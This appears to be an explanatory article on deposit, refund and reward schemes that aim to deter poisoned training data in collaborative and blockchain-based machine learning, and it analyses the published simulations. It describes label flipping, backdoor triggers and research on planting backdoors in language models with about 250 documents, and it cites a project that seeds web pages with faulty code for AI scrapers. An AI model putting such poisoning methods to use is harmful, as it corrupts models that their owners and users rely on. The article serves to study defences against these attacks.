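# Deposits and rewards as a deterrent to poisoned data in collaborative machine learning

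## What problem are deposits and rewards for shared training data meant to solve?

A deposit scheme for training data requires anyone who adds data to a shared machine learning model to lock up some money first. Contributors get the money back, sometimes with a reward, if their data passes a check, and lose it if the data fails. The schemes are meant to protect models that accept data from anyone, because some of that data will sometimes come from people who want to damage the model or get paid for data they made up.

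In *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris and Waggoner (2019) of Microsoft Research proposed a framework in which anyone could use a model's predictions for free and add examples to improve it. They had in mind applications such as recommender systems and personal assistants, which many people use and could correct.

### How a shared model learns from strangers

One test case was a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Each training example is a review with its correct label. The model has a number, called a weight, for each of 100 common words, and it predicts the label by adding up the weights of the words that occur in the review. If the prediction disagrees with the label a contributor submitted, the program shifts the weights of those words towards that label; otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. This type of model, a perceptron, can learn from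 a single example, so strangers can train it a little at a time.

Poisoned contributions go through the same steps. In label flipping, the attack that most simulations use, the attacker takes a real review, reverses its label and submits it. The attacker has an advantage because a perceptron that classifies about 85% of reviews correctly changes its weights for roughly 15% of honest contributions but roughly 85% of flipped ones.

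How much wrong labels reduce accuracy depends heavily on the model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and gave random wrong labels to a fraction of them. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear method, fell from about 90% to 87.7% with 5% of the labels wrong, 85.9% with 10% and 83.0% with 20%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point even with 20% wrong.

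Overall accuracy may not show the damage. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a vehicle-recognition experiment in which changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" (0.5% of the training set) made the model mistake trucks for cars about 96% of the time. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about three points.

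A backdoor is even harder to detect because the attacker plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Khan and Abusaqer used a small white square in the corner of the image, and the trigger worked in at least 96.7% of cases, often with almost no change in accuracy on normal images. An attacker may also need few examples. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on over 20 times more data. If a scheme charged one deposit per document, such an attacker could forfeit at most about 250 deposits, however large the honest dataset grew.

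So far the contributor has sent data that other people can inspect. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates, the changes to the weights produced by training on that data. A central server merges the updates into a new shared model and sends it to the participants. This protects privacy but makes poison harder to spot, because an update is a long list of numbers, not a picture of a 1 that anyone can see is mislabeled "0". Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *iDML* that in the pure form of federated learning the server has no training data of its own, which makes it hard to tell whether an update is valid. Poisoned data can still easily affect the shared model. Malicious participants put bad examples into their local training, and the server merges the resulting updates into everyone's model, as described in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*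 (2026), a review of federated learning.

### Why the money has to come first

The usual response to harmful conduct is to penalize it afterwards. That works when someone can identify the offender and enforce the penalty. But a contributor to an open model may be just an anonymous account that its owner can abandon.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this situation before blockchains existed. Where new identities are easy to create, people can misbehave without consequences for their reputation, and communities may respond by treating newcomers poorly until they have built a record. Banning an account does little when its owner can easily open another. One person can also secretly run several accounts at once, which security researchers call Sybil accounts, and use them to outvote or outlast the honest participants.

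A deposit is a kind of dues paid in money, except that an honest newcomer gets it back. Harris and Waggoner adopted deposits because their framework runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Every validating computer in the network runs the same code and must reach the same result, as IEEE's *Smart Contracts* explains, so no single party can change the outcome. But a smart contract controls only the money it holds. It cannot make a user pay a fine later, so any penalty has to come from money the user has already handed over.

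Blockchains charge a fee for each transaction that changes the record, in proportion to the computation it needs. On the Ethereum blockchain this fee is called gas, and Ethereum's guide *Gas fees* lists discouraging spam among the reasons for charging it. Harris and Waggoner put the fee for adding one film review at 19 to 26 US cents in May 2019, so a thousand wrong labels would have cost an attacker up to about $260. A fee's weakness as a defence is that honest contributors pay it too, at nearly the same rate. A deposit can be much larger than any fee honest contributors would accept, because they expect to get it back.

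### Where the idea came from

Deposits of this kind entered blockchain design through proof of stake, in which holders of a currency, rather than owners of computing power, decide which version of the shared record counts. Early versions had a flaw that developers called "nothing at stake". When the record split into two competing branches, a participant could sign both without penalty and be sure of backing the winner. In *Slasher*, Buterin (2014) proposed letting anyone who spotted two conflicting signatures from one account publish them. The system would then cancel the cheater's reward and pay a third of it to whoever published the signatures.

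A cheater who loses only a reward ends up no worse off than before. Zamfir recounts in *The History of Casper* (2016) how he concluded in September 2014 that deposits would be a stronger deterrent. If the reward X is interest at rate r on a locked deposit, the deposit is X/r, so at a rate of 5% a cheater who forfeits it loses twenty times the reward. Several other developers reached the same idea independently, and Harris and Waggoner cite two of the resulting systems, Tendermint and Casper, as precedents.

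The analogy with training data is limited. Two conflicting signatures prove the offence, and any computer can check them, but there is no comparable proof that a label is wrong. This difference causes much of the difficulty in the schemes for machine learning.

The other precursor is paid crowdsourcing, where researchers hire large numbers of people online to label or write data. Harris and Waggoner describe a constant struggle with spammers who submit careless or meaningless work and still get paid. Since then, workers have also been able to submit text written by language models. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those 44 researchers, 17 rejected submissions, seven withheld payment and 13 took no action against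 the workers. A worker who isn't paid loses little besides time. With a deposit, the worker would also lose money, but so would an honest worker whose writing looked artificial, and Velutharambath and colleagues consider the available signs of AI use unreliable.

### Deposit, judge and settlement

Every scheme has the same three parts, and most of the differences between schemes lie in how the designers fill them in.

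- **The deposit**, or stake, is the sum that the contributor locks up when submitting. CSIRO's *Security Deposit*, a description of the general pattern by Australia's national science agency, notes the tension in setting it: too small and cheating still pays, too large and honest people stay out or tie up money they need.
- **The judge** is whatever decides whether to accept a contribution. It can be the current model, a trusted test set or the votes of other contributors.
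- **The settlement** moves the money. An accepted contribution brings a refund and perhaps a reward, and a rejected one brings forfeiture of all or part of the deposit (blockchain developers say "slashing").

In Harris and Waggoner's deposit, refund and take scheme, contributors recover their deposits if the model's prediction still agrees with their label after a waiting period. Contributors with a record of accepted data share the forfeited deposits. A later scheme for filtering web spam, *Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (2024), uses a smart contract to measure whether a submission improves the model's accuracy on a base dataset. If it does, the contributor receives the stake plus a percentage of it, so a stake of 10 with a weight of 0.2 returns 12. If not, the contract keeps the stake.

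Microsoft's *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain* explains that rewards can come from a sponsor or from the people who added bad data. If they come only from the people who added bad data, honest contributors earn nothing beyond their refunds when nobody attacks, and they still pay the transaction fees.

Two numbers describe how good a judge is. The detection probability is the chance that the judge rejects a poisoned contribution. The false rejection rate is the share of honest contributions it rejects, and each such rejection costs an honest contributor the deposit. Some false rejections happen because the data is ambiguous. Harris and Waggoner give the example of the review "The movie is okay", which a contributor must label either happy or sad. Either label is defensible, but the contributor could lose the deposit with either one.

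### Attackers who want the payment and attackers who want the damage

Yu and colleagues distinguish two threats. In what they call an incentive mechanism attack, someone tries to collect the reward without doing the work, such as by submitting fake or useless training information. In a learning attack, someone tries to harm the model.

What a deposit can do depends on this distinction. A person who submits random labels for pay has no interest in the model and can gain only from the scheme. The scheme's designer therefore knows how much this person could gain and can set the rules so that cheating loses money on average.

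A saboteur also benefits from a damaged model in ways that lie outside the scheme. A spammer who teaches a shared spam filter to let his messages through profits from every message that arrives, and he may regard a lost deposit as a business expense. The scheme's designer cannot see that profit, so formal proofs usually assume a limit on it. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, a formal analysis from 2023, shows that honest reporting is the best strategy for the participants who validate models, given suitable penalties, but its proof assumes that no one can gain more than a fixed amount per task from outside the system. The proof does not cover a participant who would gain more than that from the damage.

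Some people want the damage for its own sake. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that offers website owners faulty code to hide in their pages, where programs gathering training data for AI companies will pick it up. The project's organisers say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Web pages require no deposit, so the project doesn't test whether one would deter such people, but it does show that some saboteurs seek a gain with no obvious monetary value.

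### Deterrence, exclusion and filtering

A scheme can keep a model accurate in three ways, and only one of them involves changing anybody's mind.

Deterrence means that attackers choose not to attack. Suppose a scheme requires a $5 deposit, pays $1 for accepted data and keeps the deposit if it rejects the data. If it rejects random labels nine times in ten, someone who submits them gains $1 with probability 0.1 and loses $5 with probability 0.9, an average loss of $4.40 per attempt. A person who knows these figures and cares only about money will not submit random labels.

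Exclusion means that attackers run out of money. A saboteur with $100 who loses $10 on each poisoned contribution can make only ten. Opening new accounts does not help, since each needs its own deposit. But the model still learns from those ten contributions, because in Harris and Waggoner's framework it learns from each one as soon as it arrives, well before anyone forfeits a deposit. Exclusion also works poorly against rich attackers. Harris and Waggoner concede that a "wealthy and determined" participant can corrupt a model, and suggest that users could then go back to an earlier version, which the blockchain preserves.

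Filtering discards bad data before the model learns from it. If a judge rejects a picture of a 1 labeled "0", the model is safe from that picture whether or not the sender loses any money. An experiment that combines a filter with deposits therefore needs a second run without the deposits to show how much they contributed.

Claims about these schemes often conflate the three. Microsoft's 2019 announcement of the framework, *Leveraging blockchain to make machine learning models more accessible*, predicted that forfeiture would "help deter" malicious contributions. The follow-up simulations could not test that prediction. In *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris (2020) gave a "good" and a "bad" simulated agent 10,000 units of money each and programmed the bad one to submit the wrong label every time, whatever its losses. Only the good agent responded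 to events, submitting less often when the model's accuracy fell. Losing deposits could bankrupt the bad agent but could not deter it, because it could not decide to stop. A test of deterrence needs attackers with a choice, either people who risk their own money or simulated agents that weigh the expected loss against the gain and can choose not to take part.

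## How does a deposit, refund and take scheme work?

Harris and Waggoner designed deposit, refund and take for projects in which nobody can supply a trusted test set. The scheme uses the shared model to check contributions, which is why they also call it self-assessment. Each contribution consists of an example x, such as the words in a film review, and the label y that the contributor gives it. The contribution passes if the current model h predicts the same label, that is, if h(x) = y.

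The scheme has four steps:

1. Deploy: the creator trains a model on some data and publishes it in a smart contract.
2. Deposit: a contributor submits (x, y) with a deposit d. The contract stores the example publicly and updates the model straight away.
3. Refund: after a waiting time t, the contributor can ask for the deposit back. The contract runs the model as it stands at that moment and returns all of d if h(x) = y. It also adds one to the account's tally of refunded contributions.
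4. Take: if h(x) ≠ y, another account that has at least one refunded contribution can report the example and take a share of d.

The creator has to train the model before using it to judge contributions, because an untrained model would be as likely to refund wrong labels as right ones. The starting dataset can be small. For one simulation, Microsoft trained the initial model on 2,000 film reviews and left the other 23,000 for simulated contributors to submit.

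The scheme relies on other contributors to notice a wrong label and submit the same x with a better one during the waiting time, much as Wikipedia's readers fix bad edits. Nobody votes on the disputed example. A correction affects the outcome only by changing the model, which then gives a different answer when the contract runs it. This is what Microsoft means when it says self-assessment "requires no oversight".

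### How long to wait and how much to deposit

The waiting time t should be long enough for people who disagree with a label to submit corrections, and Harris and Waggoner suggest a week or more. They also propose a variable wait for models that can estimate how likely a label is to be right:

t ∝ 1 / P(h(x) = y)

If the model is nearly certain of the submitted label, its prediction is unlikely to change later, so there is little reason to hold the deposit. Suppose the contract sets the waiting time t at seven days divided by the probability the model assigns to the label. A label with a probability of 0.95 waits a little over seven days, one with a probability of 0.5 waits 14 days, and one with a probability of 0.1 waits 70 days. Flipped labels usually have longer waits, but so do honest examples of something the model has not seen before.

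For the deposit, the proposed rule is:

d ∝ 1 / (time since the last update)

The deposits are meant to reduce spam and to supply money that honest contributors can later earn. Tying the deposits to time is also meant to stop the model from changing too often. Harris and Waggoner give the example of a home assistant that responds differently each time someone asks it to play the news.

This rule makes bursts of contributions expensive. Suppose a contract sets the deposit at $500 divided by the number of minutes since the last update. Someone who submits six examples in an hour, one every ten minutes, deposits $50 each time, or $300 in total. Twelve evenly spaced examples in the same hour require $100 each, or $1,200, and sixty require $500 each, or $30,000. The total rises with the square of the number of examples submitted in the hour. Opening more accounts does not lower the deposit, because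 the time is measured from the model's last update, whoever made it.

The deposit required from honest contributors also depends on the time since the last submission. A correction submitted one minute after a wrong label needs a $500 deposit, while one submitted an hour after it needs about $8. Honest contributors can usually wait for the deposit to fall if t is long enough, but an attacker who keeps submitting keeps it high for everyone.

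Some newcomers may refuse to lock up money. Harris and Waggoner suggest that a company could put its own interface in front of the contract, cover the deposits and check its users' data with its own methods. Microsoft Research gives the example of a game whose developer submits data from play and pays the transaction fees. The players then risk no money, so the deposit can deter only the company.

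### Who takes a forfeited deposit

An account that reports a bad example receives a share of the deposit in proportion to its record:

r = d × n(reporter) / (sum of n over all accounts)

Here r is the reward and n is an account's tally of refunded contributions. The 2019 paper says only that r should be proportional to the right-hand side, but Harris set the two equal in his simulations. He also made reporters wait for time t, like contributors asking for a refund.

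A reporter can claim only if their tally is above zero, so a newcomer must contribute accepted data before profiting from anyone else's mistakes. The reporter also cannot be the account that submitted the example, since an attacker could otherwise report himself and recover part of his own deposit. He can still report from a second account, but that account needs refunded contributions of its own and receives only its proportional share. Splitting contributions over several accounts gains nothing, because two accounts with five refunds each receive the same total as one account with ten.

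The last condition is that every reward should exceed a small minimum that covers the transaction fee for claiming it. According to Harris, claiming a reward from a perceptron that classified film reviews cost about 16 US cents in September 2020. If 1,000 accounts have one refunded contribution each, the formula gives each account five cents of a forfeited $50 deposit, so without a minimum nobody would have a financial reason to claim.

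### One wrong label and its correction

Suppose the waiting time is seven days, and an attacker submits a favourable film review with the label "negative" and a deposit of $50. He uses an account with no refunded contributions. Of the 100 refunded contributions so far, honest account A has 60, honest account B has 30, and the attacker's second account has 10. Two days later, a newcomer submits the same review with the label "positive" and also deposits $50.

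| Day | The wrong label | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker deposits $50, and the model shifts towards "negative" | |
| 2 | | The newcomer deposits $50, and the model shifts back |
| 7 | The model predicts "positive", so the attacker gets no refund. A takes $30, B takes $15 and the attacker's second account takes $5 | The newcomer is still waiting |
| 9 | Nothing is left to claim | The model still predicts "positive". The newcomer gets $50 back and has a tally of 1 |

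The honest accounts have taken $45, and the attacker has recovered $5 of his $50. The newcomer has made no profit yet and has paid two fees, which at Harris's September 2020 prices were about 50 cents to submit the review and about 22 cents to claim the refund. Refunds and reports are fairly expensive because the contract has to run the model to settle each one. Anyone can run the same prediction on their own computer for free, so contributors can check whether a claim will succeed before paying for it.

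From then on, the newcomer can report other people's bad data. With a tally of 1 out of 101, the next forfeited $50 deposit pays the newcomer about 50 cents, or roughly 34 cents after the fee for claiming. At that rate, the newcomer needs three forfeited deposits to earn back the 72 cents in fees.

Microsoft published demonstration software for the scheme, with test instructions that follow much the same sequence. A user named "Bad" adds incorrect data, and a user named "Good" adds correct data, gets a refund and reports Bad. According to the instructions, the software is a proof of concept and is not ready for production.

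Real claims would rarely arrive together as they do in the table, and the tallies change between claims. Suppose A takes $30 on day 7, and other contributors then receive 50 more refunds before anyone else claims. The total is now 150, so B's share falls from $15 to $10 and the second account's from $5 to $3.33, while the accounts with the new refunds can claim $16.67 between them. These claims add up to $30, but only $20 of the deposit is left. The contract therefore has to record how much of each deposit remains and never pay out more than that. Whoever claims last may get less than the share given by the formula, or nothing.

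### Deposits that nobody claims

Money can also be left over. If the attacker had earned his ten refunds on the account that submitted the wrong label, nobody could have claimed that account's $5 share. Some reporters never claim, and some honest contributors forget to ask for their refunds. CSIRO notes that deposit schemes usually have a time limit so that money does not stay locked indefinitely.

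Harris and Waggoner add two later deadlines. After time t_c, the model's creator can take whatever remains of a deposit. After time t_a, anyone can, in case the creator doesn't bother. A contract can also include an intermediate time, t_d, after which any contributor with refunded data can take the remainder. The order is:

t < t_c ≤ t_d ≤ t_a

In his simulations, Harris set t to one day instead of the suggested week, and t_a to nine days. Either agent, including the one that had submitted the bad data, could take the remainder on the ninth day.

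The first of these deadlines gives people a reason to publish models, since the creator may collect a significant part of the deposits. It also lets the creator gain when contributors forget their refunds or when rewards are too small to be worth claiming. Harris and Waggoner recommend making t_c much longer than t, partly to limit how much the creator can take. The longer period also helps an honest contributor whose label the model rejects on day 7, because the model may have changed its prediction by day 20. But reporters can claim the deposit during those 13 days, so the contributor may be too late to get it back.

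### What a correction earns

The scheme pays nothing extra for corrections. The newcomer in the example repaired the model and earned a refund and one point on the tally, the same as for any other accepted contribution. Accounts A and B only reported the wrong label, and they shared $45. Microsoft presents this as an advantage in its FAQ, where it warns would-be spammers that earlier contributors will "gladly take your deposits without submitting any more data".

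Suppose B had submitted the correction instead. B's tally would have risen from 30 to 31 on day 9, too late to affect the deposit that A and B claimed on day 7. B's share of the next forfeited $50 deposit would rise from $15 to about $15.35, a gain of 35 cents, but B would have paid 72 cents in fees. The higher tally would also raise B's share of later forfeited deposits, so the gains would eventually exceed the fees if enough people submitted bad data. But B would have had to lock up another $50 for a week and would have lost it if the model had not shifted back.

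The incentive is stronger if nobody else is going to correct the label. The model might then still predict "negative" on day 7, and the attacker would get his $50 back while A would lose the chance to take $30. The correction costs 72 cents in fees, so it is clearly worth making for A. An account with one refunded contribution could take only about 50 cents, which is less than the fees. Money alone therefore motivates only accounts with large tallies, and even they would rather someone else made the correction. Everyone else would have to care about the model itself, as people who use it every day might. Microsoft expects people who care about the model to keep contributing when nobody submits bad data.

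### Models that learn quickly and models that learn slowly

The right waiting time depends on how far a single example can move the model. A perceptron can change a lot at once. Harris and Waggoner give its update rule in their conference slides:

new weights = old weights + η × (y − ŷ) × x

Here ŷ is the predicted label and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If the prediction matches the label, y − ŷ is zero and the weights stay the same. Otherwise, with positive reviews coded as 1, negative ones as 0 and a learning rate of 1, the weight of each word in the review moves by one point. The total score of a review with 20 tracked words therefore moves by 20 points. The model predicts "positive" if the score is above zero.

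If an attacker submits a favourable review with a score of +10 as "negative", the score falls to −10. This submission changes the model's prediction to "negative", so the wrong label passes the check. If nobody intervenes before time t, the attacker gets a full refund and a higher tally. A correction would move the score back to +10 and restore the weights exactly.

If a review has a score of +30, the flipped label lowers it to +10. The model still predicts "positive", so the attacker loses the deposit. But a correction doesn't change the weights, because the perceptron already classifies the review correctly. Twenty weights therefore stay one point too low until other reviews happen to raise them.

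Harris and Waggoner warn that very sensitive models could lead to refunds for bad data before anyone can correct it. They write that such models should also require deposits high enough to discourage bursts of malicious submissions.

A nearest centroid classifier has the opposite problem. It stores the average of each class's examples, called the centroid, and assigns a new example to the class with the closest centroid. If a class already has n examples, the next one moves its centroid by 1/(n + 1) of the distance between them, or about 0.1% when n is 1,000. Harris and Waggoner also standardise the size of each example, so that nobody can move a centroid far with an extreme one. Harris tested a naive Bayes classifier as well. It learns by counting how often each word occurs in each class, so a single example again matters less as the counts grow.

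With these models, an attacker can hardly make one wrong label pass by submitting it, but honest contributors who have something new to teach can lose their deposits. Suppose reviewers start using a word such as "sick" as praise, and contributors correctly label those reviews "positive". If the positive class has 1,000 examples, it takes another 1,000 of the new kind to move its centroid halfway towards them, which takes 50 days at 20 a day. The first contributors might ask for refunds after a week, while the model still predicts "negative", and other accounts could then take their deposits. Every accepted example makes the average harder to move, so a waiting time that suits a new model may be much too short two years later.

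A longer wait helps with both kinds of model, since it leaves more time to correct a fast one and to teach a slow one. But it also ties up honest contributors' money for longer. Someone who submits ten examples a day with a $50 deposit on each has $500 locked up if the wait is one day and $3,500 if it is a week. With a fast model, a longer wait also gives others more time to move the model away from a correct label. Harris and Waggoner offer no formula for this trade-off and recommend experiments before setting the wait, t.

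Contributors can avoid most of the risk by submitting only examples that the model already labels the way they would. Harris and Waggoner note that this could bias the model towards data it already "knows". A perceptron learns nothing from such an example, yet the contributor's tally rises by one for the price of the transaction fees. Contributors are most likely to lose their deposits on the examples from which the model would learn most. Harris and Waggoner suggest that the contract could reject too much duplicate or similar data. But a correction repeats an earlier example with a different label, so the contract would have to accept such near-duplicates, and an attacker could submit them too.

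## What did simulations of deposit, refund and take show about model accuracy?

In Microsoft's published simulations of deposit, refund and take, most models kept their accuracy, the attacker lost money and the honest contributor made money. But honest submissions outnumbered poisoned ones by roughly six to one, and the published results don't include the same attack without deposits. The simulations are therefore better evidence about who gains or loses money than about whether deposits protect a model.

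### The first simulation

Harris and Waggoner trained a perceptron with weights for 1,000 common words on 8% of 25,000 film reviews and had two programs submit the rest. One program, the "Good Agent", stood for all the honest contributors, and the other, the "Bad Agent", stood for all the attackers. The Bad Agent would spend about twice as much on deposits but submitted only about one sixth as often.

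Accuracy on a hidden test set stayed at around 79%, according to Microsoft's guide to the code, *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain Simulation*. The Good Agent's balance rose, and the Bad Agent's fell. In a simpler example in the same guide, accuracy stayed at around 70%.

The steady accuracy is a weaker result than it looks. The model was first trained on 2,000 reviews, and the agents had another 23,000 to submit, most of them correctly labeled. If accuracy stayed at about 79%, the extra data added very little, and Microsoft could have had much the same model without accepting any of it. The reason to accept data from strangers is to improve the model, so a fair test would also include a model trained only on the initial 2,000 reviews.

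### Three models and three datasets

In his 2020 follow-up, Harris warned that badly chosen settings could cost participants their deposits and let the model become inaccurate over time. He tested a perceptron, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest centroid classifier on three datasets, which makes nine combinations. Each model started with 10% of the training data, and the agents then submitted every remaining example once. The two agents had these settings:

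| Setting | Good agent | Bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Most it will deposit, on average | 50 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of that limit | 10 | 3 |
| Average gap between submissions | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Chance that a label is wrong | 0.01% | 100% |
| Chance of submitting | (100 × accuracy + 15)% | 100% |

The good agent checked the model's recent accuracy on a test set before submitting. By the formula in the last row of the table, it always submitted when accuracy was 85% or higher, 85% of the time when accuracy was 70%, and 65% of the time when accuracy was 50%. It also waited if the required deposit was too high. The bad agent was willing to pay a higher deposit, so it could submit sooner after someone else's update. The waiting time was one day for refunds and reports and nine days for leftover deposits.

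| Dataset | Balances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News articles, reliable or fake (1,000 common word pairs) | The good agent gained and the bad agent lost, with the widest gap for the perceptron | The perceptron was the most accurate. Naive Bayes rose above the level it reached when trained on all the data |
| Fitness-tracker records, biking or running (9 features) | The good agent gained and the bad agent lost heavily | Naive Bayes and nearest centroid stayed close to the 97.0% and 95.1% they reached when trained on all the data. The perceptron dropped sharply several times and recovered |
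| Film reviews, positive or negative (1,000 common words) | The good agent gained and the bad agent lost most or all of its 10,000 | All three models held their accuracy. Naive Bayes did best, and reached 83.2% when trained on all the data |

Harris suggests that the perceptron had trouble with the fitness data because it learned too little from correct examples, which rarely change an accurate perceptron. A rough count of the updates supports this explanation. In an average hour, the good agent submits six examples and the bad agent submits one. At 95% accuracy, the six correct examples cause 0.3 updates on average and the single flipped label causes 0.95, so the bad agent causes about three quarters of the updates.

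At lower accuracy, the good agent causes more updates than the attacker. At 60%, the good agent submits about 4.5 examples an hour, which cause 1.8 updates, while the attacker causes 0.6. The two cause equal numbers of updates at an accuracy of about 86%. An attacker who submits one label in seven can therefore repeatedly lower the accuracy of a very accurate perceptron, and the honest data will restore it each time. These counts leave out the size of each update, so they can't be used to predict how far accuracy will drop.

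This also fits the steadier results for film reviews, where honest examples already cause more updates than flipped ones at 79% accuracy. Harris adds that the large number of features probably helped. A wrong label on a film review changes only the weights of the words in that review, while each fitness record has values for all nine features.

### What the transactions cost

Harris priced the transactions at September 2020 rates, when one ether was worth $373. Putting the perceptron on the blockchain cost about $46 for either text dataset and $13 for the fitness data. The naive Bayes and nearest centroid models are larger because they store numbers for each class separately. For the news articles, naive Bayes would have cost about $83 and nearest centroid about $100. Harris points out that this is a one-time cost, and far less than several months of hosting a comparable web service.

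Fees matter more to contributors, but Harris reports them separately from the balances, so the good agent's reported profit counts only deposits. The good agent can gain at most the 10,000 units the bad agent starts with, because nobody outside the scheme pays into it. If a unit is worth a dollar, that is at most 52 cents for each of the roughly 19,300 film reviews the good agent would submit on schedule. Submitting a review to the naive Bayes model and claiming the refund cost about 78 cents in fees. At those prices, honest contributors would have lost money overall even after taking everything the attacker had. Cheaper transactions or larger deposits would change this calculation.

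### Six correct labels for every wrong one

If both agents kept to their schedules, about 3,200 of the 22,500 film reviews, or one in seven, had the wrong label. Many models can tolerate that much bad data without deposits. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment with handwritten digits, 20% wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by about seven points and that of a random forest by less than one. They used random wrong labels and different models, so their figures don't carry over directly, but they make it plausible that Harris's slower models would have been nearly as accurate with no money involved.

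In this simulation, deposits can affect the model's accuracy only by excluding the bad agent once it runs out of money. The model learns from each contribution before judging it, so the simulation cannot test whether deposits filter out bad data. It cannot test whether they deter the bad agent either, because that agent cannot decide to stop. An attacker that starts with 10,000 units and forfeits 50 on one submission an hour is bankrupt after 200 submissions, a little over eight days. At seven reviews an hour, the film reviews last about 134 days. The simulated bad agent lost money more slowly if its deposits were smaller or it got some of them back, but once it could no longer pay, the model learned only from honest data.

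To measure the effect of exclusion, Harris would have needed a second run with the same agents and order of submissions but no deposits. Any drop in accuracy without deposits would be the effect of making the attacker pay. If accuracy were the same in both runs, it would be due to the honest majority.

The simulation also leaves out corrections, since Harris's agents submitted each example only once. The model rejected flipped reviews based on what it had learned from other reviews. This makes the result somewhat more impressive for slow models, which recognised most of the bad data without corrections. But the simulation does not test whether contributors would notice and repair errors in time.

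### An honest agent with a test set and no rivals

The good agent uses a test set to decide when contributing is safe, but the scheme's intended users may not have one. Harris suggests that users could keep hidden test sets or rely on an organisation that publishes ratings of models. Without either, honest contributors might keep paying deposits to submit data that a corrupted model will reject.

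The good agent's caution also hurts the model, because the agent contributes less when the model most needs correct data. The effect is mild in the simulation, where the agent still submits 65% of the time to a model that is right only half the time. Real people may leave altogether, and Microsoft tells would-be spammers that others will notice a badly performing model and "stop contributing to it".

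With an error rate of 0.01%, the good agent would mislabel only about two of its 19,300 film reviews. Its correct labels can still fail the check, because the check relies on the model's predictions, which are sometimes wrong. A naive Bayes classifier with an accuracy of 83% disagrees with about 17% of correct labels. The good agent submits around 144 reviews a day, so about 24 of them would fail if the model did as well on contributed reviews as on the test set. The bad agent submits 24 flipped reviews a day, of which about 20 would fail. By this estimate, more than half the rejected contributions would come from the good agent.

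The good agent still profits, largely because it has no honest rivals. Only the bad agent can report the good agent's data, and it has too few refunded contributions to take much of each deposit. With about four refunds a day against the good agent's 120, the bad agent's share of a 50-unit deposit is less than two units. The rest stays in the contract until the ninth day, when the good agent has a chance to take it back. These leftovers produce a pattern that repeats every nine days, which Harris noticed in his charts of the balances.

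In a real crowd, other honest contributors would hold most of the refunds and could take the 48 units as soon as the one-day wait was over. The money would stay among honest people, but it would move from those whose correct data the model rejects to those with the longest records. A newcomer who submits one correct review with a deposit of 50 would have about a 17% chance of failing the first check, and so would lose up to 8.5 units on average if others claim the deposit. These losses don't appear when a single agent stands for all honest contributors, because its balance shows only the group's combined gain or loss.

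### An attacker who never changes plan

Harris's bad agent submits about once an hour throughout the simulation. It doesn't save its money for a burst of submissions, choose the most damaging examples or hold back when it is likely to lose a deposit. The perceptron's repeated drops in accuracy suggest that timing could matter, since a flipped label harms a perceptron more when the model is accurate and honest updates are rare. One such drop might be enough for an attacker who needed a wrong answer only at a particular moment, even if the model recovered afterwards.

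The agents also start with equal balances. Harris left to future work how much an honest agent would need to spend to stop a much richer attacker. His code is public and lets users change the agents, so this would be easy to test. A larger balance would delay exclusion. If the bad agent in the example above had a million units instead of 10,000, it could lose 50 an hour for more than two years, and the simulation would run out of film reviews long before then.

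### A version that pays for corrections

*Leveraging Centric Data Federated Learning Using Blockchain For Integrity Assurance* (Ben Chaabene, Amayed and Cheriet, 2022) tested a related design that also allows corrections. The owner of a model puts up reward money in advance. Contributors pay a deposit to add data, and anyone who finds a wrong entry can fix it and collect a reward and a refund. The contract stores large files outside the blockchain and keeps only a short code that identifies each file, which allows more complex models than the ones Harris used.

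The simulation again had one good agent and one malicious agent. Accuracy rose from 78% to 82.9% for a film-review model and from 59% to 63% for a model that recognises pictures of hot dogs. The malicious agent's balance fell almost to zero.

These gains are hard to attribute to the deposits because the good agent was repairing the malicious agent's data and both datasets were growing while the malicious agent was running out of money. Ben Chaabene and colleagues don't report a run without the scheme. A useful control would keep the good agent's repairs but remove the deposits, since correcting a label helps a model with or without them. The malicious agent kept adding data as its balance shrank, so the experiment gives no more evidence of deterrence than Harris's does.

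The paper leaves it unclear how many film reviews the initial model had trained on. It gives the starting dataset as 25,000 reviews, which grew to 25,500 in six days, but elsewhere states that the initial model had trained on 20,000 of the 25,000. If the model had already trained on all 25,000, a gain of almost five points from 2% more data would be surprisingly large. If it had trained on 20,000, some of the gain may come from reviews that the researchers already had. The hot dog dataset grew only from 1,000 to 1,100 pictures, and a change of four points in accuracy could be partly chance if the test set was small. With 250 test pictures, for example, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about three points.

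Ben Chaabene and colleagues also write that, because they ran the experiment locally, they "didn't consider the influence of malicious node behaviors on data quality". They may mean hostile accounts on a public network rather than the malicious agent in their own experiment, since they go on to recommend software that detects malicious participants on Ethereum. Even if so, they tested only one known attacker in a closed setting, although they designed the system for an open network.

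### Simulations with more agents and more settings

Later work has varied the design more often than it has repeated Harris's experiment. *Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* simulates users submitting data over 50 rounds, with bad actors flipping the labels. Accuracy and good actors' balances both rose. But the scheme adds data to the model only if it passes an accuracy test, and that filter could have raised accuracy without any stakes. The paper leaves tests of different stake sizes to future work. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Malicious Behaviors in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, have participants judge by voting, so their work tests a different method of judging.

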